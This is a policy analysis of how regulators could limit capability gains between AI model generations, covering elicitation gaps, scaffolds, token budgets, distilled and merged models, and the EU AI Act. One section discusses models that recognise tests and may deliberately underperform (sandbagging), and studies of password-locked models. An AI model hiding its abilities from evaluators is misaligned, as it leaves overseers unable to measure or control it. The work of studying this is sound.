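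A harsh remedy encourages caution before training but concealment afterwards. If every breach led to deletion, a 16% chance of breach on a billion-dollar run would mean an expected loss of $160 million. Lowering the target to 2.7 points would cut that to $50 million, so the company would have a strong reason to leave a margin. Once it had trained a model that was too strong, however, it would lose $1 billion if the breach were found, so it would have a strong reason to hide the breach, for example by testing the model carelessly. Reducing the company's next allowance instead gives it much less reason to cheat, but also less reason to be careful. A regulator can use harsh remedies more safely if an outside evaluator runs the decisive tests and sees the results at the same time as the company.

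## How far tests fall short of what a model can do

Even an outside evaluator with no stake in the result sees only what a model does during the test. The same model might do better with another prompt, better tools, more running time or some fine-tuning. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and the *elicitation gap*, G, is the ability that stays hidden:

G = C − M

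Here C is the model's true capability and M is its measured capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it is difficult to show a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has found might bring it out. In practice, C has to mean something like the best result a skilled and well-funded user could get.

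### Why the gap matters more for a limit on steps

A step limit compares two measurements, each with its own gap:

M(new) − M(old) = [C(new) − C(old)] − [G(new) − G(old)]

The measured step between two models is the true step minus the growth in the gap between what a model can do and what tests show. Testing the new model less thoroughly therefore makes the step look smaller.

| | True capability | Measured capability | Gap |
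|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 150 | 148 | 2 |
| New model | 158 | 152 | 6 |
| Increment | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The new model passes with a measured step of 4, although the true step is 8.

A step limit still works if the gap is the same for both models. If the evaluator had missed 6 points in each, the measured step would have been 8, and the rule would have blocked it. Under a fixed ceiling, a gap of 6 always makes the measured score 6 points too low. But a regulator can allow for this by setting the ceiling 6 points lower, and companies still have all the room beneath it. The same caution would leave no room under a step limit of 5. If gaps can be anywhere from 0 to 6 points, the gap can grow by as much as 6 from one model to the next, so the regulator would have to lower the limit by 6.

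The gap can grow even if no one cheats, because customers and researchers have had months to learn how to get the most from the old model and almost no time with the new one.

The hidden ability can loosen the next limit. Suppose users find better ways to use the new model after its release, and its measured score rises to 158. If that score becomes the baseline, the rule allows the next model to score 163. Capability could then rise by 13 points in two generations under a rule meant to allow 10. Under a fixed ceiling of 155, the new model would have been found in breach once it scored 158.

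### Gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these gains in terms of training compute. It defined an improvement's *compute-equivalent gain* as how many times as much training compute the model would have needed to perform equally well without the improvement. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and submitted the one that a second model rated highest. It beat a version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

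Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. If each generation may use at most twice the training compute of the one before, a gain of 5 is equivalent to log2 5 ≈ 2.3 generations.

Individual estimates are rough because they come from the papers that introduced the techniques, and the researchers had a reason to pick benchmarks on which their techniques did well. A very large gain may also mean only that extra training compute does little for that task. Developers now build some of these techniques into their models, so ordinary tests today show some of the ability that was considered hidden in 2023.

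METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With the same simple software around the model, base GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of them, and the June 2023 GPT-4, which had OpenAI's post-training, succeeded at 30%. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the model choose among several possible actions at each step. Success rose by another 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the version of the model. METR's experiment supports the weaker claim that the two had about equal effects, and most of the gain from elicitation came from post-training that the developer had already done.

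More recent studies focus on the *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, managing its memory and deciding when to call it again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding runs spoiled by a software fault raised the gap for Opus to 28 points.

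Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. This is a problem for a step limit, because tests that use a single standard scaffold could fall slightly short of what one model can do and far short of what its successor can do. Part of the difference between the scaffold and the simple loop may have come from their different tools. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the scaffold's planning more useful.

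Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger but less controlled data set, a public leaderboard with results for 18 models. After allowing for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a better scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. A scaffold that helped one model sometimes made another worse. However, the comparisons are mostly with one general-purpose scaffold, and the better scaffolds may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks.

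METR (2026) found a much smaller gain from better scaffolds on software tasks. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models, and compared them with the results from its own general scaffolds. Claude Code beat the general scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the data and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither product was clearly better. Once a scaffold is competent, refining it further may add little on software tasks. METR notes that both products are designed for a human user who checks in on the work, which nobody does during its tests.

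A single badly chosen setup can understate a model's capability by more than the gain a limit allows between generations. Starace cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That is a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds, which on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 corresponds to about 12 index points, more than twice a 5-point limit.

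### A curve instead of a score

*Running-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually cap it by limiting the total number of tokens the model reads and writes. With a higher limit, the model can explore more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. Its score therefore varies with the limit, and a single score measures its performance at only one limit.

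The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the choice of point matters for cyberattack skills. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives 80% time horizons at two budgets, for one recent model and for the frontier. The table uses the recent model as the baseline and the frontier as its successor.

| Tokens per task | Baseline | Successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours | 3 |
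| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours | 3.5 |

The ratio is similar at either budget if both models get the same one. But if the evaluator gives the baseline 50 million tokens and the successor 2.5 million, the ratio is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the stronger model appears half as capable as the weaker one.

Testing both models with the same token budget can still understate the step between them. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a pair of models follows these trends, a step of one doubling at the low budget is 1.6 doublings at the high one, or a factor of 2^1.6 ≈ 3. A limit of k = 2 that relied on tests at the low budget would allow this threefold step.

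Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones only the newer model could have finished. In a separate AISI experiment, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks had no success until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

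The effect varies widely by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the budgets on several benchmarks well above their usual levels and let models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
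| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budget for the software tests was already large, so the software result doesn't show that running time is unimportant there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software benchmarks by about 25%. As with the software result, METR saw little gain above an already large budget, and the preliminary time horizon of Opus 4.5 barely moved when it got four times its usual 8 million tokens. No single correction factor would work for every test.

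McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range. For a step limit, this gives

M(new, B) − M(old, B) ≤ d for every budget B in the range

where M(new, B) is the new model's score when it may spend B on each task. Someone still has to choose the top of the range. On AISI's simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so the highest budget an evaluator tries may not be high enough. The regulator would also have to choose between equal numbers of tokens and equal amounts of money. A new model may cost several times as much per token, so equal token budgets would show how ability changed but not what an attacker with $10,000 could newly do.

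### Models that may recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that notices a test might behave more safely than it otherwise would, or deliberately underperform on a test of ability (*sandbagging*).

Evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a serious limit on what their tests can establish. Ivanov quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, saw no egregious misalignment in an early version but found that the model openly expressed a high level of awareness. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and disagreed mainly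 about how sensitive the alignment assessment had been. It thought awareness might have weakened the results. Kaplan raised the same doubt about Fable 5.2's good scores for behaviour.

These warnings concern tests of how a model behaves. None of them shows that a model lowered its score on a test of ability, which is the kind of test a capability limit depends on. Still, the same awareness of being tested would make deliberate underperformance possible. Apart from contamination and faulty scoring, a model cannot easily score above its ability, so the risk is mainly that tests understate it. If awareness rises from one generation to the next, any resulting gap between score and ability is likely to grow too, so it would not cancel out when the generations are compared.

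Fine-tuning offers some protection against underestimating a model, because training it to do a task well can bring out abilities that it did not show when asked. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models they had built to hide known abilities. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many there were. When there were no good examples but someone could grade the answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability.

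*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on their own. The method is also least reliable where a regulator would need it most, when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, because nobody can write good examples of that ability.

### Narrowing the gap

The most obvious remedy is to test both models equally hard, with the same tools, budgets and number of attempts. The computing cost seems manageable. AISI's cyber tests averaged about $10 a run with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that price, testing two models on 100 tasks, with five attempts and three scaffolds each, would take 3,000 runs and cost about $30,000. Skilled labour may be harder to find. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study.

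Testing two models with equal effort can still underestimate one more than the other, because a scaffold can suit one model and hinder another. To find a system's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues advise trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. The best of several noisy results tends to be too high, but if the evaluator tries the same number of scaffolds on each model, most of this error should cancel when the models are compared.

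Testing standards also have to change over time, and the old model has to be retested when they do. AISI has used a budget of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber horizons, and a regulator that raised the budget to 50 million for the new model would have to rerun the baseline with it too. If an evaluator improved its scaffold, as METR did in 2024, and tested only the new model with it, the extra 8 points from the scaffold would look like progress in the model. Companies would welcome retesting because it raises the baseline. The regulator should therefore accept a higher baseline only if the new model was tested with the same improvements.

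Fine-tuning both models on the tested tasks would reveal more of what they can do, including some abilities hidden by deliberate underperformance. The AI Futures Project suggests this for tests of AI research skills, together with automated auditors that review a company's work for signs that it trained a model to underperform. The evaluator needs access to the models' weights or a powerful fine-tuning service, and has to guard the fine-tuned models closely if the tasks are dangerous. Enough fine-tuning also teaches the models new abilities, so their scores may be too high. Fixing the amount of fine-tuning for both models would reduce that problem.

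Outside testers with internal access could compare a company's claims with how its staff actually use the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a precedent. Access does not make a tester fully independent. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about 1.2 times the first estimate for GPT-5, though the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR's judgment also depended on there being no important changes in the model's design or training incentives, which outsiders can confirm only with the company's help.

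Whatever gap remains calls for a safety margin. Under a fixed ceiling, Davidson and colleagues suggest making the test easier to pass, for example by counting a task as solved at a low success rate, so that safeguards apply earlier. A step limit needs a different kind of margin, because a lower pass mark raises both models' scores and much of the effect cancels. The margin has to come off the allowed step:

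M(new) − M(old) ≤ d − m

where m is the most that the gap is likely to have grown. With d = 5 and m = 2, the measured step may be at most 3. To estimate m, a regulator could record how much each earlier model's score rose in the year after its first test, as people learned to use it. The margin would be in addition to any allowance for statistical error in the index. For time horizons, where cheap tests turned a threefold step into an apparent doubling, the limit at the low budget would have to fall from 2 to about 1.5. Paying for the larger budget seems better than blocking companies because of an avoidable error.

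### Whether a compute limit avoids the problem

Training compute has no elicitation gap, because counting the operations used in training doesn't depend on how well the model performs in tests. But what the permitted model can do remains uncertain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main thresholds based on training compute, including the European Union's, impose no obligation on the compute used to run a model. A company could train a model within a twofold limit and then let it work 20 times as long on each task. It could also release the model and leave customers to build better scaffolds, which many more people can afford than training a frontier model.

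Some later improvements help the old and new models equally, so they do not widen the step between them. These improvements still change what people have to deal with, even without a new model. Others help mainly the larger model, as Davidson and colleagues found with several techniques. If the new model used twice as much training compute, and a technique that works only on that model has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the step is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 × 5 = 10.

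A capability limit has the same weakness after a model is released, but the initial test can at least include the best scaffolds and largest budgets available at the time. Whether an old model with a new scaffold counts as a new generation is a separate question.

A regulator that limits compute could also add controls on how long models run. Ansari lists 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, checking and restricting how people run models, and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. Most require a company or cloud provider to cooperate, and none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. If the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can choose how long the model runs.

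## When a fine-tuned, distilled or merged model is a new generation

Instead of pretraining from scratch, companies often make a new model from one or more existing models by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or similar means. The result is a *derivative*. If a step limit exempts derivatives, a company can make its largest gains through them. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 22 index points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

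But if every update counts as a new generation, the limit also covers routine fixes. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model. The model had been mixing English and Chinese, so DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but its results slightly worse. A regulator would learn little from a two-week full test of that change.

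### What each kind of derivative changes

**Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.** DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, its chat model of December 2024, but gave it different post-training, which combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. R1-Zero, an experimental version, was trained only with reinforcement learning. It is the model in Epoch AI's earlier example, where a large gain in mathematics took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

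| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved much less in that area. The model also became easier to misuse. When DeepSeek tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with its external filters switched off, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%. R1 needed a new safety study, although it would probably have stayed within a twofold limit on training compute.

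**Distillation** trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an early version of R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, so one pass through them with a student of 7 billion parameters takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

By the same formula, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18,000 times as much. Yet *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that the student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. V3 scored 39.2%, although it has almost a hundred times as many parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, reached only 47.0%.

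Distillation can work with far fewer examples. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. The examples probably drew out abilities that the model had gained in pretraining, so the result would not carry over to every base model.

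**Merging** combines the weights of several models that share the same design. The simplest method is a weighted average, where W1 and W2 are the same weight in the two parents:

W = λW1 + (1 − λ)W2

Averaging all 671 billion weights of two DeepSeek models takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, less than a trillionth of the compute used to pretrain V3. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes Chimera, a model made by merging R1 with V3-0324, an improved V3. Most of the weights in these models belong to "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. Chimera takes its experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Without further training, it performed about as well as R1 on a mix of mathematics and conversation tests while writing 40% fewer tokens.

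General reasoning ability rose fairly smoothly as Klagges and colleagues increased R1's share of the mix, but some behaviour changed abruptly. For example, R1 writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. Merged models with at least 50.4% R1 usually wrote it too, and those with less generally did not. A company that tested a 45% mix could therefore be wrong about how a 55% mix behaves.

**Pruning and quantisation** make a model smaller. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink a model of 671 billion weights from 671 gigabytes to about 336. Scores usually stay the same or fall slightly, so neither method raises ability per token. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can make more attempts for the same money, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

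**New tools** don't change a model's weights or use training compute, but the results for scaffolds show that they can raise a score by more than a 5-point limit allows. A rule based only on changes to the weights would therefore miss some large gains.

### Ways to decide what counts

A regulator could count only models from a new pretraining run as new generations. Such runs are expensive and hard to hide, so disputes would be rare. But the rule would exempt R1, the models distilled from it, and Chimera, while counting a small, weak model trained from scratch. A company could also avoid the rule fairly easily by resuming the pretraining of an old base model with new text and calling the result an update.

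Another option is to count a derivative once its added compute exceeds a certain share of the original's, such as 10%. Some legal tests take this form, and a company can calculate the share before it starts. The difficulty is that the share says little about the gain. It was about 20% for R1-Zero and practically zero for Chimera. For the student with 7 billion parameters, suppose that pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and so took 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP:

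- If only the student's own fine-tuning counts, the added compute is 0.04%.
- If the pretraining of the teacher's base model also counts, it is nearly 800%.

A threshold low enough to catch the student on the first count would also catch many routine updates. On the second count, the student would easily exceed the threshold, but a weak student model trained from a large teacher would count as an enormous step.

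Capability gain over the parent model is a better measure of what people worry about, but it requires defining the parent. R1's literal parent is V3's base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the base model scored 64.4%, V3 75.9% and R1 84.0%. R1 therefore gained 19.6 percentage points over the base model and 8.1 over V3. If base models served as baselines, almost any competent post-training would look like a large step.

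A company could also choose a parent model that makes the step look small. DeepSeek published scores for three intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Baseline | Score on AIME 2024 | Step to R1 (79.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 39.2% | 40.6 points |
| R1-Dev1 | 59.0% | 20.8 points |
| R1-Dev2 | 74.0% | 5.8 points |
| R1-Dev3 | 78.1% | 1.7 points |

If a rule limits how much a model can gain over its parent, a company could save a version near the end of training, name it the parent and report only the small gain made after that. The rule can prevent this by measuring from the most recent ancestor that has had a full assessment, meaning all the tests and supervised use that a regulator requires before a model can become a baseline. Dev3 had not had a full assessment, so it could not be the baseline however good its scores were.

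### When small updates add up

The choice of baseline matters most for a long series of updates. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 150, the limit is 5 points, and ten updates each add 2 points.

| Update | Score | Gain over parent | Gain over the assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 154 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 156 | 2 | 6 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 170 | 2 | 20 |

If each update is measured against its parent, all ten pass and the model gains 20 points, more than a year of progress at the recent rate. If the baseline stays at 150, the third update fails.

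The baseline has to move, because otherwise the step limit would become a fixed ceiling at 155. It should move only after a full assessment. The company could submit the second update, at 154, for assessment and measure later updates from there once it passed. It would then need assessments at 158, 162 and 166 before releasing the tenth update at 170. Ten updates would therefore require four full assessments instead of ten.

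Measurement error is another reason to keep the baseline fixed between assessments. The error used earlier for the difference between two models is ±3.5 points, so a 2-point update is too small to measure reliably, and about 8% of such updates would appear to exceed the limit by chance. The total gain of 20 points has the same error, so it is clearly not a minor change.

Anthropic already works in a similar way, though without a limit. It publishes a comprehensive risk report from time to time, and the system card for each new model explains what changed since the last one. The August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July. The releases around that time were small steps on Anthropic's capability index.

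| Model | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Anthropic may skip slow tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping them is reasonable for one small update, but a series of small updates could add up to a large gain in capability without such a trial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the next release's results on biological threats as a modest improvement and adds, "The frog continues to boil." He thinks this update is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that Anthropic's method would detect such a crossing in advance.

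As with Epoch AI's index, new data can change the measured size of a past step. In the September scores, Mythos 5.1 was about 2.5 points above Mythos 5. In Kaplan's December figures, the gap was 4.7 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which have the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 respectively.

Quick automated tests could compare every update with the assessed model, and a full assessment would be needed only when the total gain approached the limit. Anthropic's former rule on accumulated gains used a similar trigger. The thoroughness of the screening could depend partly on added compute, but any update that used a stronger model's outputs or another model's weights should get the more thorough screening, however little compute it took.

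The same procedure can cover new tools. If the company assessed its model with a simple set of tools and now sells it with much better ones, the regulator can test the new combination of model and tools against the old one. A combination that gains more than 5 points should count as a generation, because customers and staff face the same increase in ability whether it comes from weights or software. This works for a company's own products, but customers also build tools, and the regulator can find out what those tools have added only by retesting the model periodically.

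### Baselines for merged models

A merged model has at least two parents, and they may have very different strengths. Using the weaker parent as the baseline would make Chimera a large step from V3-0324, although it is no more capable than R1. The stronger parent is the better choice if it has had a full assessment. Where a rule has separate limits for each hazard, the baseline can be whichever parent is stronger in that hazard:

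C_h(child) − max(C_h(parent 1), C_h(parent 2)) ≤ d_h

This still misses some dangerous combinations. One parent might find a usable software flaw 80% of the time but exploit one only 5% of the time, while the other has the opposite strengths. Each would complete an attack 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the time. A merged model with both strengths would succeed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time without being better than the stronger parent at either stage. This is another reason to test whole attacks as well as their separate stages. Merging does not always combine the parents' strengths this fully, but Klagges and colleagues cite a merge of a mathematics model and a programming model that beat both parents on reasoning tests.

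If neither parent of a merged model has had a full assessment, the baseline should be their last assessed common ancestor. Otherwise a company could develop two branches from the same model, add 4 points of different skills to each, and merge them into a model that had gained more than 5 points.

Merging also complicates compute limits. Nardo's 2023 proposal would count a merged model's training compute as the sum of its parents' compute, so a shared base model would be counted once for each parent. If a company fine-tuned ten copies of one model and merged them, the result would have about ten times the original's counted compute. Under a twofold limit, the company could then use the merged model as the baseline for a new pretraining run about 20 times as large as the original. Counting shared ancestors only once would close this loophole.

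### Whether a weaker student is a step

A distilled model that stays weaker than its teacher does not raise the highest level of capability its developer has reached. If the developer has fully assessed the teacher, there is a good case for approving the student after light testing. The teacher has to count as a generation, even if the developer never releases it. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train smaller Llama 4 models. If only released models counted, a developer could make a very large jump in private and sell a series of students that each looked like a small step.

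A student may also catch up with its teacher through further training. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, further reinforcement learning raised the smallest R1 student from 28.9% to 43.1% on AIME 2024. Another group's model, made from the 32-billion-parameter student, reached 79.7%, compared with 79.8% for R1. These are derivatives of derivatives, and one more round of training might have taken the larger one past R1. The exemption should therefore end once the student matches the teacher in any hazard, even if its general score is still lower.

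The answer is different when the student belongs to another company. Suppose company A's best model scores 170 and company B's scores 150, and B trains on A's outputs until its next model reaches 165. The new model scores 5 points below A's, but 15 points above any model B has handled before. As with any company that is catching up, B's last assessed model seems the right baseline unless A has shared enough of what it learned.

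Developers have their own reasons to prevent this kind of copying. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed certain distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Such safeguards would slow a company trying to leap ahead by copying, but a regulator could not rely on them, because a few thousand ordinary answers may teach a student model a lot.

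### One set of weights under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Tests based on pretraining or added compute would rightly treat the pair as one generation.

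A capability test could treat two versions of a model that share one set of weights as two models, because safeguards affect scores. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 shared one set of weights, but Mythos 5.1 scored 61% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 56%. The pair before them scored 45% and 42%. The size of the step between those two generations depends on which versions the regulator compares.

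| | To Fable 5.1 (56%) | To Mythos 5.1 (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| From Fable 5 (42%) | 14 points | 19 points |
| From Mythos 5 (45%) | 11 points | 16 points |

A company that wanted to make the step look small would compare the old Mythos with the new Fable. The distortion can be much larger in subjects that the safeguards cover. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable had declined, and 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

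Both names should share a single entry in the regulator's records, scored on the version with the fewest safeguards. Relaxing safeguards later would then not count as a new generation. It could still be dangerous, since many more people might gain access to abilities that only approved users had before, but a rule on access would deal with that better than a step limit. Version numbers don't show whether a model is a new generation either. The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 sounds minor, but it raised the score on Epoch AI's index by about 10 points.

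### New reasoning training on an old base model

OpenAI's o1 was probably a derivative of GPT-4o. It involved no new pretraining run, and its added compute was probably below 10%, so it would have been exempt under either of the first two tests. It gained about 14 index points, which made it a new generation under both capability tests. That classification is better, because OpenAI had released nothing comparably strong at reasoning before o1.

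The case is harder when a company applies its latest post-training to an old base model. Suppose the old chat model scored 130, the company's best assessed model scores 165, and the retrained model scores 163. The retrained model is 33 points above the old chat model, its last assessed ancestor, but slightly weaker than a model the company already knows well. If the retrained model and the best model had the same post-training, most of what staff learned from the best model should apply to the retrained one.

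For general ability, the baseline should be the best model the developer has fully assessed, even if the retrained model was not built from it. The right baseline for alignment is less certain. In Kaplan's audits, Claude models with weaker base models behaved worse, so the retrained model would still need its own alignment tests.

Ancestry remains useful for a developer with no assessed model of its own, such as a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the developer can use the original model's assessment as its baseline. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can apply methods that nobody knew when the original passed its assessment, and fine-tuning s1-32B took only 1,000 examples. A regulator could not find and test every such derivative, so it would have to assess an open-weight model with the best post-training known at the time and leave room below the limit for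 improvements from later methods.

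## Legal tests for when a modified model is a new model

Several laws and guidelines already define when a changed AI model or product counts as a new one. These definitions determine who must test, document or report the model, but they don't limit how far it may exceed its predecessor. Misclassifying a model therefore usually leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missing report. Under a step limit, the same mistake could block a harmless model or exempt a very large jump.

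### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for models and for systems. A system is a product built around one or more models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and some other uses count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

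Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a high-risk system already in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

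Some changes are easy to classify. In an example from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for shop jobs, then uses it to pick employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Those changes are probably substantial. An update in which the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer and much more accurate one is harder to classify. The answer depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement, and CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. A large step between models could therefore pass as a planned change.

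In another of its examples, a hospital uses several linked systems. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk, and system C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. A's vendor updates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not substantial, but C may now work less well, because nobody tested it with the new risk scores. A step limit would have the same difficulty with products that combine several models, since a small step in one model can have larger effects elsewhere in the product.

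These rules do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The Act will generally apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

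The test also fits general-purpose models badly, for two reasons given in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025). First, these models have no single intended purpose that could change. Second, exempting planned changes would require the developer to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

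### The one-third rule

For models, the Act does not settle who is responsible after one company modifies another's work, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In principle, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indicative test, the guidelines use compute:

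C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. The approximation C ≈ 6ND shows why this makes sense. If fine-tuning updates all N parameters on D(modification) tokens, then

C(modification) ÷ C(original) = 6N·D(modification) ÷ 6N·D(original) = D(modification) ÷ D(original)

Because the size of the model cancels out, the rule for ordinary fine-tuning depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original training run. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach its small models to reason.

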